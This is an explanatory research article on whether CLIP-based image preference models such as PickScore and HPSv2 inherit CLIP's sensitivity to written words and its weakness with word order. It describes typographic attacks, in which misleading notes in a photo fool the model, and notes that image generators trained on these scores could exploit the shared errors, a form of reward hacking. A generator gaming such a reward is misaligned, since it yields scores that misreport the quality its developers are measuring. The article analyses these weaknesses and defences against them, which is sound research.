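# Do image preference models built on CLIP keep CLIP's weaknesses?

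## CLIP and the preference models trained from it

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Its developers need to tell good pictures from bad ones, but asking people about every picture is slow and expensive. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks, called preference models, to predict what people would choose. A preference model takes a prompt and an image and returns a number; the higher the number, the more likely people are to prefer that image to others made for the same prompt. PickScore and HPSv2, both from 2023, are widely used examples. Their developers took CLIP, a network that OpenAI published in 2021 for matching images with text, and trained it further on records of which images people had picked. This further training is usually called fine-tuning, and the network it starts from is called the backbone.

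CLIP had known faults before anyone built a preference model on it. Words written in a picture can affect its output more than the object the picture shows, and it often fails to capture how the words of a caption fit together. Fine-tuning on human choices might remove these faults, leave them in place, or add new ones from the people who made the choices. This matters because developers use the preference models' scores both to compare image generators and to train them.

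### How CLIP scores an image

CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Neither encoder receives the other's input, and the comparison comes only at the end, between one finished vector and another. This design is a dual encoder. For a caption $x$ and an image $y$, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

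$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)}{\lVert E_{\text{txt}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\text{img}}(y)\rVert}$$

Suppose each vector had three numbers instead of several hundred. A photograph of a clock is (2, 1, 2), the caption "a clock" is (1, 2, 2) and the caption "a taxi" is (2, 2, −1). All three vectors have length 3. Multiplying the photograph's numbers by the matching numbers in the clock caption and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 4 = 8. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, 3 × 3 = 9, gives a cosine of 8/9, or 0.89. The same calculation for the taxi caption gives 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 and a cosine of 4/9, or 0.44, so the clock caption is the better match.

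Real cosines lie much closer together, so CLIP multiplies them by a scaling factor before turning them into probabilities with a softmax, which compares their exponentials. At a factor of 100, cosines of 0.28 and 0.26 become 28 and 26, and the softmax assigns about 88% to the first caption and 12% to the second.

To train the encoders, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and computes the cosine of every image with every caption, over a billion combinations, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. Training then pulls the vectors of the real pairs together and pushes the others apart. For image $i$ in a batch of $N$, with scaling factor $s$, the quantity to minimize is

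$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(x_i,y_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(s\cos(x_j,y_i)\big)}$$

which is small when the image's own caption beats the other captions in the batch. The same calculation runs in the other direction, from each caption to all the images, and the final loss averages the two. Training also sets the value of $s$, which Radford and colleagues capped at 100 to keep the process stable.

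This procedure trains CLIP only to match each picture with the caption that came with it, not to judge whether the picture is attractive or even whether the caption is accurate in every detail.

### Two weaknesses

Typographic sensitivity is the tendency of a score to follow words written in an image instead of what the image shows. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed everyday objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them. One picture shows a clock and a note that reads "taxi". Offered the labels "clock" and "taxi", a CLIP-type model gave the clock 12.4% and the taxi 87.6%. (At a scaling factor of 100, that lopsided split needs a cosine gap of only about 0.02.)

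OpenAI described the effect in 2021 and called it "a new vector of attack". Its explanation starts with units inside CLIP that respond to a concept in any form, so that a drawing, a photograph and the written name can all activate the same unit. Reading also helps with the training task, since a photograph of a shop sign may well have come with a caption that names the shop. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP had learned to recognize text in images without any separate training for it. A preference model sometimes needs this ability. If the prompt asks for a bakery with the word "Bread" over the door, the score should depend on those letters. The score is wrong when the prompt asks for actual bread and an image that shows none gets credit for containing the written word.

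The compositional blind spot is the failure to tell apart captions, or images, that combine the same elements differently. "The horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" contain the same words, so a text encoder that merely added up a vector for each word would give both sentences the same result, and every image would score the same on both. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this the bag-of-words effect in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* and treat it as well documented for CLIP-style encoders.

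CLIP's text encoder is a Transformer, a type of network that takes word order into account, so its vectors for the two sentences will differ somewhat. But training does little to make that difference meaningful. CLIP has to match a picture of a grazing horse to its caption among 32,768 captions gathered from across the web. Hardly any of the others will mention both a horse and grass, and one that reversed the two would be very unlikely, so picking out the nouns is nearly always enough. During CLIP's development, Radford and colleagues tried the matching task with a text encoder that ignored word order. The system still learned about four times more efficiently than when it had to predict the caption's words, which fits this account.

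If a prompt asks for a red cube on a blue sphere and the image generator swaps the colors, a scoring model with the same fault rates the wrong image about as highly as the right one.

### The preference models

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, built the first model of the family, the Human Preference Score (HPS). They took their data from the logs of a public Discord channel, where a bot answered each prompt with several Stable Diffusion images, and they counted the image a user sent back for refinement as the user's choice. HPS is 100 times the cosine between the prompt's vector and the image's vector, so it is CLIP's own score with altered encoders.

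PickScore also keeps CLIP's design, but starts from a larger model, ViT-H/14, from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of OpenAI's method. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected preferences through a web application that showed users two images for a prompt they had written and let them pick one or declare a tie. A new image then replaced the rejected one, and this repeated until the user changed the prompt. The users were volunteers who wanted the images, rather than paid raters judging other people's prompts.

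HPSv2 uses the same larger backbone, but its data was collected differently. According to GitHub's *HPS v2* (2023), the model's project page, annotators ranked images that several generators had made from the same prompt. Some prompts were captions of ordinary photographs, and others came from Stable Diffusion users and were cleaned up by ChatGPT. The release note for HPSv2.1, a 2024 update, attributes the update to "higher quality datasets" and mentions no change of backbone.

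Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the fourth CLIP descendant, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*. For MPS, they collected separate ratings for aesthetics, detail, agreement with the prompt and overall quality. They argued that earlier models lose much of the detail in the image and the prompt by reducing each to one vector. MPS adds a cross-attention layer to CLIP's two encoders, so that each part of the image can draw on individual words of the prompt before the model computes a score.

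Two models with other backbones are useful for comparison. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, started from BLIP, an image–text network that can process a caption with the image already in view, and hired trained annotators to rate and rank the pictures. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, moved to Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model, meaning a large language model that accepts images as well as text. (Su and colleagues give the backbone as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a later version; the HPSv3 paper itself names Qwen2-VL.)

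| Model | Backbone and design | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | CLIP ViT-L/14, dual encoder | 25,205 choices over 98,807 images |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14, dual encoder | Pick-a-Pic: 583,747 training examples |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14, dual encoder | HPDv2: about 798,000 paired choices over 430,000 images |
| HPSv2.1 | No change from HPSv2 announced | Size not given |
| MPS | CLIP ViT-H/14 with cross-attention | MHP: 918,315 image pairs, 607,541 images |
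| ImageReward | BLIP with cross-attention | 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL-7B | HPDv3: 1.17 million comparisons |

The datasets differ in size and in who wrote the prompts. Pick-a-Pic records people's preferences among images generated from their own prompts, while HPDv2 and MHP record annotators' preferences among images generated from other people's prompts. PickScore and HPSv2 use the same kind of backbone, so that can't explain a difference between their scores on a test. If PickScore and ImageReward differ, the cause could be the backbone, the raters, the images, or the training.

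### Uses of the scores

The simplest way to use a preference model is to generate many images and keep the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues tried this with 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the random starting noise and adding stock phrases such as "award-winning" to the prompt. Human judges preferred PickScore's selection to that of the unmodified CLIP backbone 71.3% of the time.

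Preference scores can also help sort training data. Wu and colleagues used HPS to score a large collection of generated images, selected those that scored clearly high or low for each prompt, and added "Weird image." to the start of the low-scoring images' prompts. After they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these images and prompts, users could tell it to avoid the kind of image labeled "Weird image."

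Researchers also use preference models to compare generators, by averaging a score over many images. The HPSv2 project maintains a ranking of this kind. The average scores of 22 generators run from 23.55 to 27.86 on HPSv2, and from 14.51 to 31.34 on HPSv2.1. The project page warns users not to compare scores across the two versions, or across images made from different prompts. The practice continues in *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (November 2026), a paper on faster image generation that measures its results with PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, among others.

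The most demanding use of a preference model is training an image generator. The generator produces images, the preference model (called a reward model in this role) scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator so that later images score higher. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used PickScore directly as a training objective for FLUX.2-dev, a recent generator, more than three years after PickScore appeared. They also trained their own reward model on about 5 million votes, building it on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, so CLIP is no longer the automatic choice for new work. But the older scores remain convenient. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) uses the published HPSv2 model as a reward for generators that produce an image in a single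 step.

These uses can overlap. In one experiment, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 on a mixture of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore, which is the score of an ordinary CLIP. It then compared methods on five measures, three of which were these same training rewards. A fourth was an aesthetic score, and such scores usually come from a small predictor attached to CLIP's image encoder. That leaves ImageReward as the only measure with a different backbone. If CLIP and its descendants share an error, a generator could learn to exploit it, and most of the five scores would rise.

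### Inherited and acquired errors

A preference model's bias is inherited if the backbone already had it and it survived preference training, or acquired if it was absent or weak in the backbone and preference training added it. In principle, the two are easy to tell apart by comparing how the preference model and the network it started from perform on the same test.

Testing whether a preference model keeps CLIP's weaknesses requires comparing it with the CLIP network it was trained from. "CLIP" refers to a training method as well as a model, and Westerhoff and colleagues found that CLIP-type models trained on different data differ in how easily words written in an image mislead them. HPS was trained from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, whereas PickScore, HPSv2 and MPS were trained from OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14. A difference between PickScore and OpenAI's original CLIP may therefore come from differences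 between the two original CLIP networks and not from training on human preferences. Even when MPS is compared with the right network, a change in its behavior could come from its new layers or its new training data.

For each error in one of these scores, we therefore ask whether the score's own backbone already had it and, if so, whether training on human choices reduced it, increased it or left it unchanged.

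## What preference training changes in CLIP and what it leaves

Preference training can remove one of CLIP's faults only if the training examples count against that fault. The examples are people's choices between images, and which faults they can correct depends on how the training uses each choice.

### One training step

A PickScore training example consists of a prompt $x$, two images $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the user's choice between them. The network first gives each image a score $s(x,y)$ as CLIP would, by multiplying the cosine by the scaling factor. A softmax turns the two scores into a predicted probability that the user picked the first image:

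$$\hat p_1=\frac{\exp s(x,y_1)}{\exp s(x,y_1)+\exp s(x,y_2)}$$

Kirstain and colleagues write the user's actual choice as a pair of numbers $(p_1,p_2)$: (1, 0) for the first image, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the choice:

$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{2}p_i\,(\log p_i-\log\hat p_i)$$

If the user picked the first image, this reduces to $-\log\hat p_1$. A softmax over two scores depends only on the difference between them, so the same loss can be written as

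$$L=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_1)-s(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

which is the form Xu and colleagues give for ImageReward.

One of the Pick-a-Pic prompts is "A panda bear as a mad scientist". Suppose CLIP gives two images cosine similarities of 0.22 and 0.21 with this prompt. At a scaling factor of 100, the scores are 22 and 21, and the softmax assigns 73% to the first image. If the user picked the first image, the loss is 0.31 and the update is small. If the user picked the second, the loss is 1.31, and a larger update raises its score relative to the first. If the user marked a tie, the update moves the two scores closer together.

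HPSv2's data start as rankings. An annotator who ranks four images implicitly makes six pairwise choices, and each pair can go through the same calculation.

### How much training the models received

Training PickScore took less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. Kirstain and colleagues ran 4,000 steps of 128 examples each, or 512,000 examples in total, a little less than one pass through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, rose to 3 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 500 steps and then fell steadily. The paper mentions no frozen layers, so training presumably updated all of both encoders. Every 100 steps, the team measured accuracy on a separate validation set, and they kept the most accurate version.

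Each prompt in the training set appears in about 16 examples on average, because users kept comparing new images for the same prompt. To stop a few frequently repeated prompts from dominating, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each example in inverse proportion to the number of examples with its prompt.

Even this brief training changed CLIP's choices a good deal. On choices by users that the network had not trained on, the unmodified backbone scored 60.8% and PickScore 70.5%. Human judges, who had not written the prompts themselves, scored 68.0%. (Random guessing scores 56.8% and not 50%, since the measure also gives credit for ties.)

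Zhang and colleagues trained MPS with the same batch size and peak learning rate, but for 30,000 steps, or about 4.3 passes through their training data. ImageReward's developers found that their BLIP network soon began to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. They got their best results by freezing 70% of its transformer layers and training the rest at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.

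### What a single choice can change

A much simpler model than CLIP makes it possible to follow the effect of a choice exactly. Let the score be $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ lists some features of an image and its prompt, and $w$ gives the weight of each feature. Write $\Delta\phi$ for the features of the chosen image minus those of the rejected one. The loss is then $-\log\sigma(w\cdot\Delta\phi)$, and its gradient is

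$$\nabla_w L=-\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

A training step of size $\eta$ moves the weights against the gradient:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot\Delta\phi)\big)\,\Delta\phi$$

The factor in front of $\Delta\phi$ is a scalar, so each update is a multiple of the difference between the two images, and the total change in $w$ is a sum of such multiples. If the training pairs never differ along some direction, the weight along that direction keeps its starting value, no matter how long training lasts or how careful the raters are.

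Suppose a model scores images on three features: how well the image matches the prompt, how appealing it is, and how prominently the prompt's words appear in it as writing. A crude stand-in for CLIP is $w=(1,0,1)$, which ignores appeal and rewards written words as much as a match. Someone then compares two images without writing and picks the one that matches the prompt slightly better and is clearly more attractive. The feature difference is $\Delta\phi=(0.2,0.5,0)$, so $w\cdot\Delta\phi=0.2$ and $\sigma(0.2)\approx0.55$. With step size 1, the update is 0.45 times $\Delta\phi$, and the new weights are about (1.09, 0.225, 1). The score now rises with appeal, but the weight on written words is unchanged because neither image contained any.

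If the rejected image contains the writing instead, and the two images are otherwise equal, then $\Delta\phi=(0,0,-0.5)$. The model had scored the wrong image higher, so the third weight drops from 1 to about 0.69. Four pairs like this in a row would push that weight below zero.

| The chosen image was | $\Delta\phi$ | New weights, starting from (1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| a better match and more appealing | (0.2, 0.5, 0) | (1.090, 0.225, 1) |
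| a worse match but more appealing | (−0.2, 0.5, 0) | (0.890, 0.275, 1) |
| the one without writing | (0, 0, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0.689) |
| the one with writing | (0, 0, 0.5) | (1, 0, 1.189) |
| more appealing, and also had writing | (0, 0.5, 0.4) | (1, 0.201, 1.161) |

The last row shows how preference training can unintentionally strengthen a bias. If posters and book covers tend to look polished, people who choose them for their looks also train the model to give higher scores to images with lettering.

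The bias toward written words also shrinks when the images in a pair differ in their writing but the writing doesn't affect raters' choices. For example, if raters declare a tie or pick at random, the average update is $\eta\,(0.5-\sigma(w\cdot\Delta\phi))\,\Delta\phi$, which pulls the unwanted weight toward zero. The bias stays fully intact only when such pairs are missing or training is too short for them to matter.

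A feature can also lose influence while its weight stays the same or rises. If image A matches the prompt better than image B by 0.1, and B is more appealing by 0.6, the starting weights put A ahead by 0.1. After the update in the table's first row, A gets 0.109 for its better match and B gets 0.135 for its appeal, so B scores higher even though the weight on matching has gone up.

### Where the linear argument breaks down

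Training the linear model changes only the weights on the features. Full fine-tuning also changes the layers that compute the features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed a network with two linear layers, one that computes features and one that combines them into an output. They proved that fine-tuning changes the features for directions that occur in the training inputs but leaves them unchanged for directions at right angles to all of those.

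Part of the linear argument therefore holds, but the output along an untouched direction can still change because the final layer has adapted to features that did change. This can reduce accuracy in practice. Across ten image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning a whole network was more accurate than training only its final layer on familiar kinds of images (85% against 83%) but less accurate on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%). Their theory uses a different loss and single images instead of pairs, so it doesn't fully apply to PickScore.

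In a dual encoder, the text vector plays the part of the final layer. Suppose both encoders are linear, with the text encoder multiplying its input by a matrix $A$ and the image encoder multiplying its input by a matrix $B$. A choice between two images whose inputs differ by $\Delta v$ changes $B$ only along $\Delta v$, so an image direction $u$ at right angles to $\Delta v$ keeps its features $Bu$. But the same choice also moves the prompt's vector toward $B\Delta v$. The credit for $u$ then changes in proportion to

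$$(B\,\Delta v)\cdot(B\,u)$$

which is the overlap between the features people chose on and the features of $u$. If CLIP stored appeal and writing in completely separate directions, choices based on appeal would leave the credit for writing alone. If the two overlap, that credit drifts up or down as a side effect.

The drift may be smaller in PickScore than in some other models. Kumar and colleagues traced much of the damage to a randomly initialized final layer, which has to change a lot and changes the features in the process. Starting from a well-trained final layer reduced the movement of the features by a factor of 10 to 100. PickScore adds no new layer to CLIP, but MPS adds a randomly initialized one, so by this reasoning its encoders could drift more.

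The exact result can also fail because of the training algorithm. Optimizers such as Adam, which most developers of large networks use, rescale each weight's update separately. The total update is then no longer a multiple of $\Delta\phi$, so the weights can move along a direction that mixes several of them even if no pair differs along it.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, would gradually weaken a feature that the training pairs don't affect. This can't have mattered much for PickScore, because its learning rates over all 4,000 steps add up to only about 0.006. With the usual form of weight decay, even a very strong setting of 1 would have shrunk the weights by about 0.6%.

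These effects can just as easily strengthen CLIP's response to written words as weaken it, because they aren't targeted at CLIP's faults and no training example favors either direction.

### Every comparison has a single prompt

In Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2, MHP and ImageReward's dataset, people choose only between images made for the same prompt, never between texts for the same image.

This leaves a large part of the score unconstrained. If the network added 5 points to every score under one prompt, it would add them to both images in each comparison, and the loss would stay the same. CLIP's design doesn't allow arbitrary additions, but a prompt vector close to the average image vector has much the same effect, because it gives every image a high score. That is a good reason for the warning on HPSv2's GitHub page against comparing scores across images made from different prompts. A preference model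 could also rank images well for every prompt and still fail to identify which of two captions describes a given image.

Comparisons under a single prompt could in principle teach the network about composition. Let prompt P be "a red cube on a blue sphere" and prompt Q "a blue cube on a red sphere", with image vectors $a$ for a picture of P and $b$ for a picture of Q, both scaled to length 1. A scoring model that understands both prompts must satisfy

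$$E_{\text{txt}}(P)\cdot(a-b)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad E_{\text{txt}}(Q)\cdot(b-a)>0$$

Adding the two conditions gives

$$\big(E_{\text{txt}}(P)-E_{\text{txt}}(Q)\big)\cdot(a-b)>0$$

If the two prompts have the same vector, the model must pick the same picture for both, so training on both comparisons would force the text encoder to distinguish them. Training on the comparison for P alone does not, because the network can satisfy it by scoring pictures of red cubes on blue spheres higher whatever the prompt. It would then pick the same picture for Q.

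Pick-a-Pic's procedure is very unlikely to produce the necessary second comparison, in which someone judges the same or similar images under a prompt with the colors reversed. When a user edits the prompt, the application generates new images instead of showing the old pair again. Similar images might appear elsewhere under the reversed prompt, but few users have a reason to write both versions.

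In an experiment in their supplement, Kirstain and colleagues tried a loss closer to CLIP's original one. The softmax covered every image in the batch instead of only the two that the user had seen. With 128 examples per batch, the chosen image was compared with up to 255 others, most of them made for unrelated prompts. The researchers expected this to preserve CLIP's general abilities with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy was 65.2%, above the unmodified backbone's 60.8% but well below PickScore's 70.5%, and they dropped the idea. They reported no test of whether CLIP's general abilities survived.

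This experiment compared each prompt with additional images from other prompts, but it didn't compare each image with competing captions. CLIP's original training does both. As in that training, the nouns alone were usually enough to reject the additional images. Training the text encoder on composition would require near-misses in the batch, such as a second prompt with the same objects and colors in different roles.

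### What the training pairs contain

The images in the pairs differ in general appearance. Pick-a-Pic's images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and several versions of Stable Diffusion XL, at different guidance scales. The guidance scale controls how strongly a generator follows the prompt, and higher settings tend to give more vivid images. Users usually preferred images made at a scale of 9 to those made at 3, and Dreamlike's images to those of Stable Diffusion 2.1. A network can learn many of these preferences without using the prompt.

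In MHP, 80% of the pairs come from two different generators, and the other 20% from a single generator with different settings. HPDv2 is even more mixed, with nine image sources that include diffusion models, older types of generator and real photographs, according to the overview by Zhang and colleagues. Two images from such different sources will often differ so much in overall quality that people hardly need to check the details of the prompt to choose between them.

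The papers on PickScore, ImageReward and MPS don't report how often the paired images differ in written words, and nobody seems to have published a count since. ImageReward's annotators checked their images against a list of seven problems and found distorted bodies in 21.14% of images and repeated objects in 3.16%, but the list had no entry for lettering. None of the ten Pick-a-Pic prompts that Kirstain and colleagues print as examples specifies words to appear in the image, though "Alexander the Great, cover art, colorful" might well produce some letters.

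The pairs to count are those in which only one image contains legible words from the prompt, and the count would have to separate prompts that ask for those words from prompts that don't. Counting every image with lettering would be too broad, because the image generators of 2022 and 2023 often produced garbled letters. A model that learns to penalize garbled letters may still give just as much credit for a correctly spelled word from the prompt. Running text-recognition software on the public images would be a fairly easy first pass.

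Compositional near-misses are harder to count. The datasets must contain some, because a generator that gets the colors of a cube and a sphere right in one image may swap them in the next. But MHP's annotators gave a single rating for how well an image agreed with its prompt, covering quantities, attributes and positions as well as missing and extra objects. The published totals therefore don't show how many pairs contained the right objects in the wrong arrangement.

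Raters who notice a compositional error may still have reasons to overlook it. ImageReward instructed its annotators that fidelity (roughly, whether objects look right) and harmlessness usually matter more than agreement with the prompt, except when one image matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse in other respects. Under these rules, a well-drawn image with two colors swapped can be ranked above a correct image with a malformed hand. In the linear model, that choice lowers the weight on matching, as in the table's second row.

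Researchers could work around the missing counts by replacing the human choices with artificial ones. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), which studies differences in individual taste, does this in one set of experiments. It keeps Pick-a-Pic's images and captions but generates the preferences from a known formula, then fits the formula's weights to 100 pairs at a time. The same method, with a formula that penalized written words, could show whether the pairs vary enough in lettering for a model to learn the penalty.

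### What to expect of each weakness

The clearest prediction is that preference training should increase the weight given to visual appeal and reduce the relative influence of the prompt, because training pairs very often differ in appeal and people respond to it. Kirstain and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared PickScore with its backbone. PickScore often scored the more attractive image higher, sometimes even when it matched the prompt less closely.

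Zhang and colleagues report similar results. On MHP, an unmodified CLIP matched human ratings of prompt agreement on 82.7% of pairs, while PickScore matched them on only 70.9%. PickScore's architecture reached 70.8% when they trained it on their own data, so the low score isn't specific to Pick-a-Pic's users. MPS, whose training included separate ratings for prompt agreement, scored 83.9%. These numbers need some caution because the paper doesn't specify which size of CLIP it tested, and its rows for HPS and HPSv2 are almost identical in all four categories, which is odd for two models with different backbones and different data.

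Preference training may somewhat improve a model's performance on composition tests that ask it to choose between two images for one prompt, at least for errors that raters notice and mind. It does not directly help with choosing between two captions for one image, so on those tests a preference model should do about as well as the CLIP model it was built on, or worse if fine-tuning has weakened the text encoder's already limited sensitivity to word order.

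The prediction for written words depends on how often legible prompt words distinguish the two images in a pair, which nobody has counted. If they rarely do, PickScore and HPSv2 should be about as easy to mislead with writing as the ViT-H/14 network they came from. A clear drop in sensitivity would suggest that raters rejected images with such writing or ignored the writing, and a rise would suggest that they favored it or something else that tends to come with it. Drift from full fine-tuning could also change sensitivity in either direction, so a small difference from ViT-H/14 would be weak evidence about the raters.

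## Sensitivity to written words in images

The CLIP network that PickScore and HPSv2 started from responded strongly to written words in images, so both models could have inherited this response. Researchers have measured it on several sets of images and traced much of it to a small number of components in the image encoder.

### How a written word reaches CLIP's image vector

Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described CLIP's sensitivity to written words in 2021, and researchers now call deliberately exploiting it a typographic attack. An attacker needs only a pen or a text tool, not access to the network. Goh and colleagues attributed the effect to single units that respond to a concept in any form, including as a written word. Later studies examined how information about text in one part of an image reaches the vector that CLIP compares with the caption.

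The image encoders behind HPS, PickScore and HPSv2 are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small square patches and give each patch its own vector. An extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch and collects information from layer to layer through components called attention heads. Each head assigns weights to the patches and the class token itself, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the class token. The encoder turns the class token's final state into the image vector, so a written word can affect the score only if some head copies information about it into the class token.

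To find out where CLIP's image encoder recognizes written words, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, used pictures of 100 kinds of objects and animals, each printed with the name of a different kind. They trained two simple classifiers on the class token after every layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually through the layers. Accuracy on the word stayed low at first, then rose steeply in the second half of the encoder and passed 99% by the last layer in every model tested.

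They also measured each head's attention to writing by printing words along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs and recording what share of the head's attention fell on that strip. A few heads in the second half of the encoder had far higher shares than the rest, and the word classifier's accuracy began to rise steeply only after those heads.

Because a head could attend to writing without causing errors, Hufe and colleagues tested the effect of switching heads off. They started with the head that attended most to writing, set its contribution to the class token to zero, and tested the model again. They left a head off if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and stopped once accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped by about one percentage point. In OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14, they switched off 24 of the 384 heads they counted. Accuracy on the pictures with misleading words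 rose from 54.1% to 75.3%, while accuracy on the same pictures without the words fell from 83.7% to 83.4%.

When Hufe and colleagues forced these heads to put more of their attention on the class token itself, and so less on the patches, the printed words had less influence. Forcing more attention onto the patches made the attack stronger.

Without these heads, ViT-H/14 could still recognize written words to some extent. Its accuracy at matching pictures of words to a short list of candidates fell from 63.5% to 51.3%.

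Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found the responsible heads in a different way. Take one head and one direction in the space of its outputs. Let $A_j$ be the head's attention to patch $j$, and $V_j$ the amount of that direction in the patch's contents. The head then passes on a total of $F=\sum_j A_jV_j$. Attention comes from a softmax over raw scores $s_j$, and raising the raw score of patch $j$ changes the total at the rate

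$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j}=A_j\,(V_j-F)$$

Suppose a head divides its attention 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 among three patches. The first patch shows part of a word and contains the direction with strength 2. The other two don't contain it. The total is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the rates are 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. Only the patch with writing has a positive rate, so the head is passing on writing along this direction. Liu and colleagues drew thousands of random directions for each head and computed the share of positive rates that fell on patches with writing. They selected the heads whose share stood out from the others in the same layer.

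For ViT-H/14, this took 24 seconds and 1,280 images. Liu and colleagues tested the result on RTA-100, a set of photographs with misleading handwritten notes. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 76.2%, and the model chose the written word in 14.4% of photographs, down from 42.0%. Their default setting selects 15 heads. A stricter setting that selected only four still achieved more than half of the improvement, with an accuracy of 66.5%.

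In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) worked with features instead of heads. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal vector down into a few features from a large dictionary, on a smaller CLIP model. Suppressing the features that respond to writing also defended the model against misleading text in images, most effectively in the middle layers.

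If much of CLIP's sensitivity to written words depends on a few attention heads, preference training could weaken it by changing only a small part of the network. But the training data would need examples in which relying on the words in an image leads to the wrong choice.

### How often the written word wins

The SCAM benchmark of Westerhoff and colleagues, the source of the clock with the "taxi" note, gives the best comparison of CLIP-type models. Nine people took its 1,162 photographs with different phones, indoors and outdoors. The photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 handwritten words. Each photograph also has two edited versions. In the clean version, the team painted over the word in the note's own color. In the digital version, they put the same word back in a standard typeface and the original ink color.

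The model compares each photograph with two labels, the object's name and the word on the note, so random guessing would be right half the time. Across 99 CLIP-type models, accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with handwritten notes than on matching photographs without notes, and 36 points lower with digital notes.

The table shows the results for four of these models, including the ones that the CLIP-based preference models were built from. LAION-2B is a public collection of about two billion image–text pairs.

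| CLIP model and training data | Preference models built on it | Clean | Handwritten | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | HPS | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | none discussed here | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | PickScore, HPSv2, MPS | 99.2% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | none discussed here | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |

PickScore and HPSv2 started from a network that picks the written word over the object in 37% of the photographs but makes almost no mistakes when the note is blank. HPS started from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which picks the written word in 60% of them. If HPS turned out to be easier to mislead than PickScore, this difference between the backbones would be the first explanation to check.

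The two ViT-L/14 rows have the same architecture, so the 22-point gap between them must come from the data or other details of training. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the data mattered a lot in ten versions of a smaller model, ViT-B/16, whose accuracy with handwritten notes ranged from 68% to 92%. A version trained on an unfiltered web collection scored 88.7%. Another, trained only on the images in that collection that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 had rated as close matches to their captions, scored 71.2%. Westerhoff and colleagues think the filter passed on ViT-L/14's weakness to the new model through the data. This is plausible because a picture with its own caption written in it is likely to score well with CLIP and pass the filter.

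A model may score well on attacked photographs only because it can't read the notes in them. One small model in the benchmark scored 89.2% on the clean photographs and 90.8% on those with notes. It was trained on relatively little data and may never have learned to recognize written words. A preference model with the same problem couldn't judge whether an image shows the right words when a prompt asks for a sign or a book title.

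Larger notes did more damage. This is a problem for anyone who trains a generator on such a score, because the generator can make letters of any size.

### What happens after preference training

Searches of arXiv found no paper that compares PickScore or HPSv2 with the CLIP ViT-H/14 model they were fine-tuned from on images with added misleading or prompt-matching words. Such a test may exist elsewhere. The available evidence comes from generators trained on preference scores and from other models built on CLIP.

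The closest observation comes from Ban and colleagues, who trained image generators on PickScore and on their own reward model. They report that some reward models can encourage "unrequested garbled text", but they don't tie the problem to PickScore in particular. To prevent it, they had a vision-language model inspect the images and cancel any positive preference reward when it found such text.

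A reward could have this effect in at least two ways. It might score images higher when the prompt's words appear in them as writing, a bias inherited from CLIP, while the generator fails to spell those words properly. Or it might have learned from human choices that lettering goes with polished images, in which case any letters would raise the score. The observation alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

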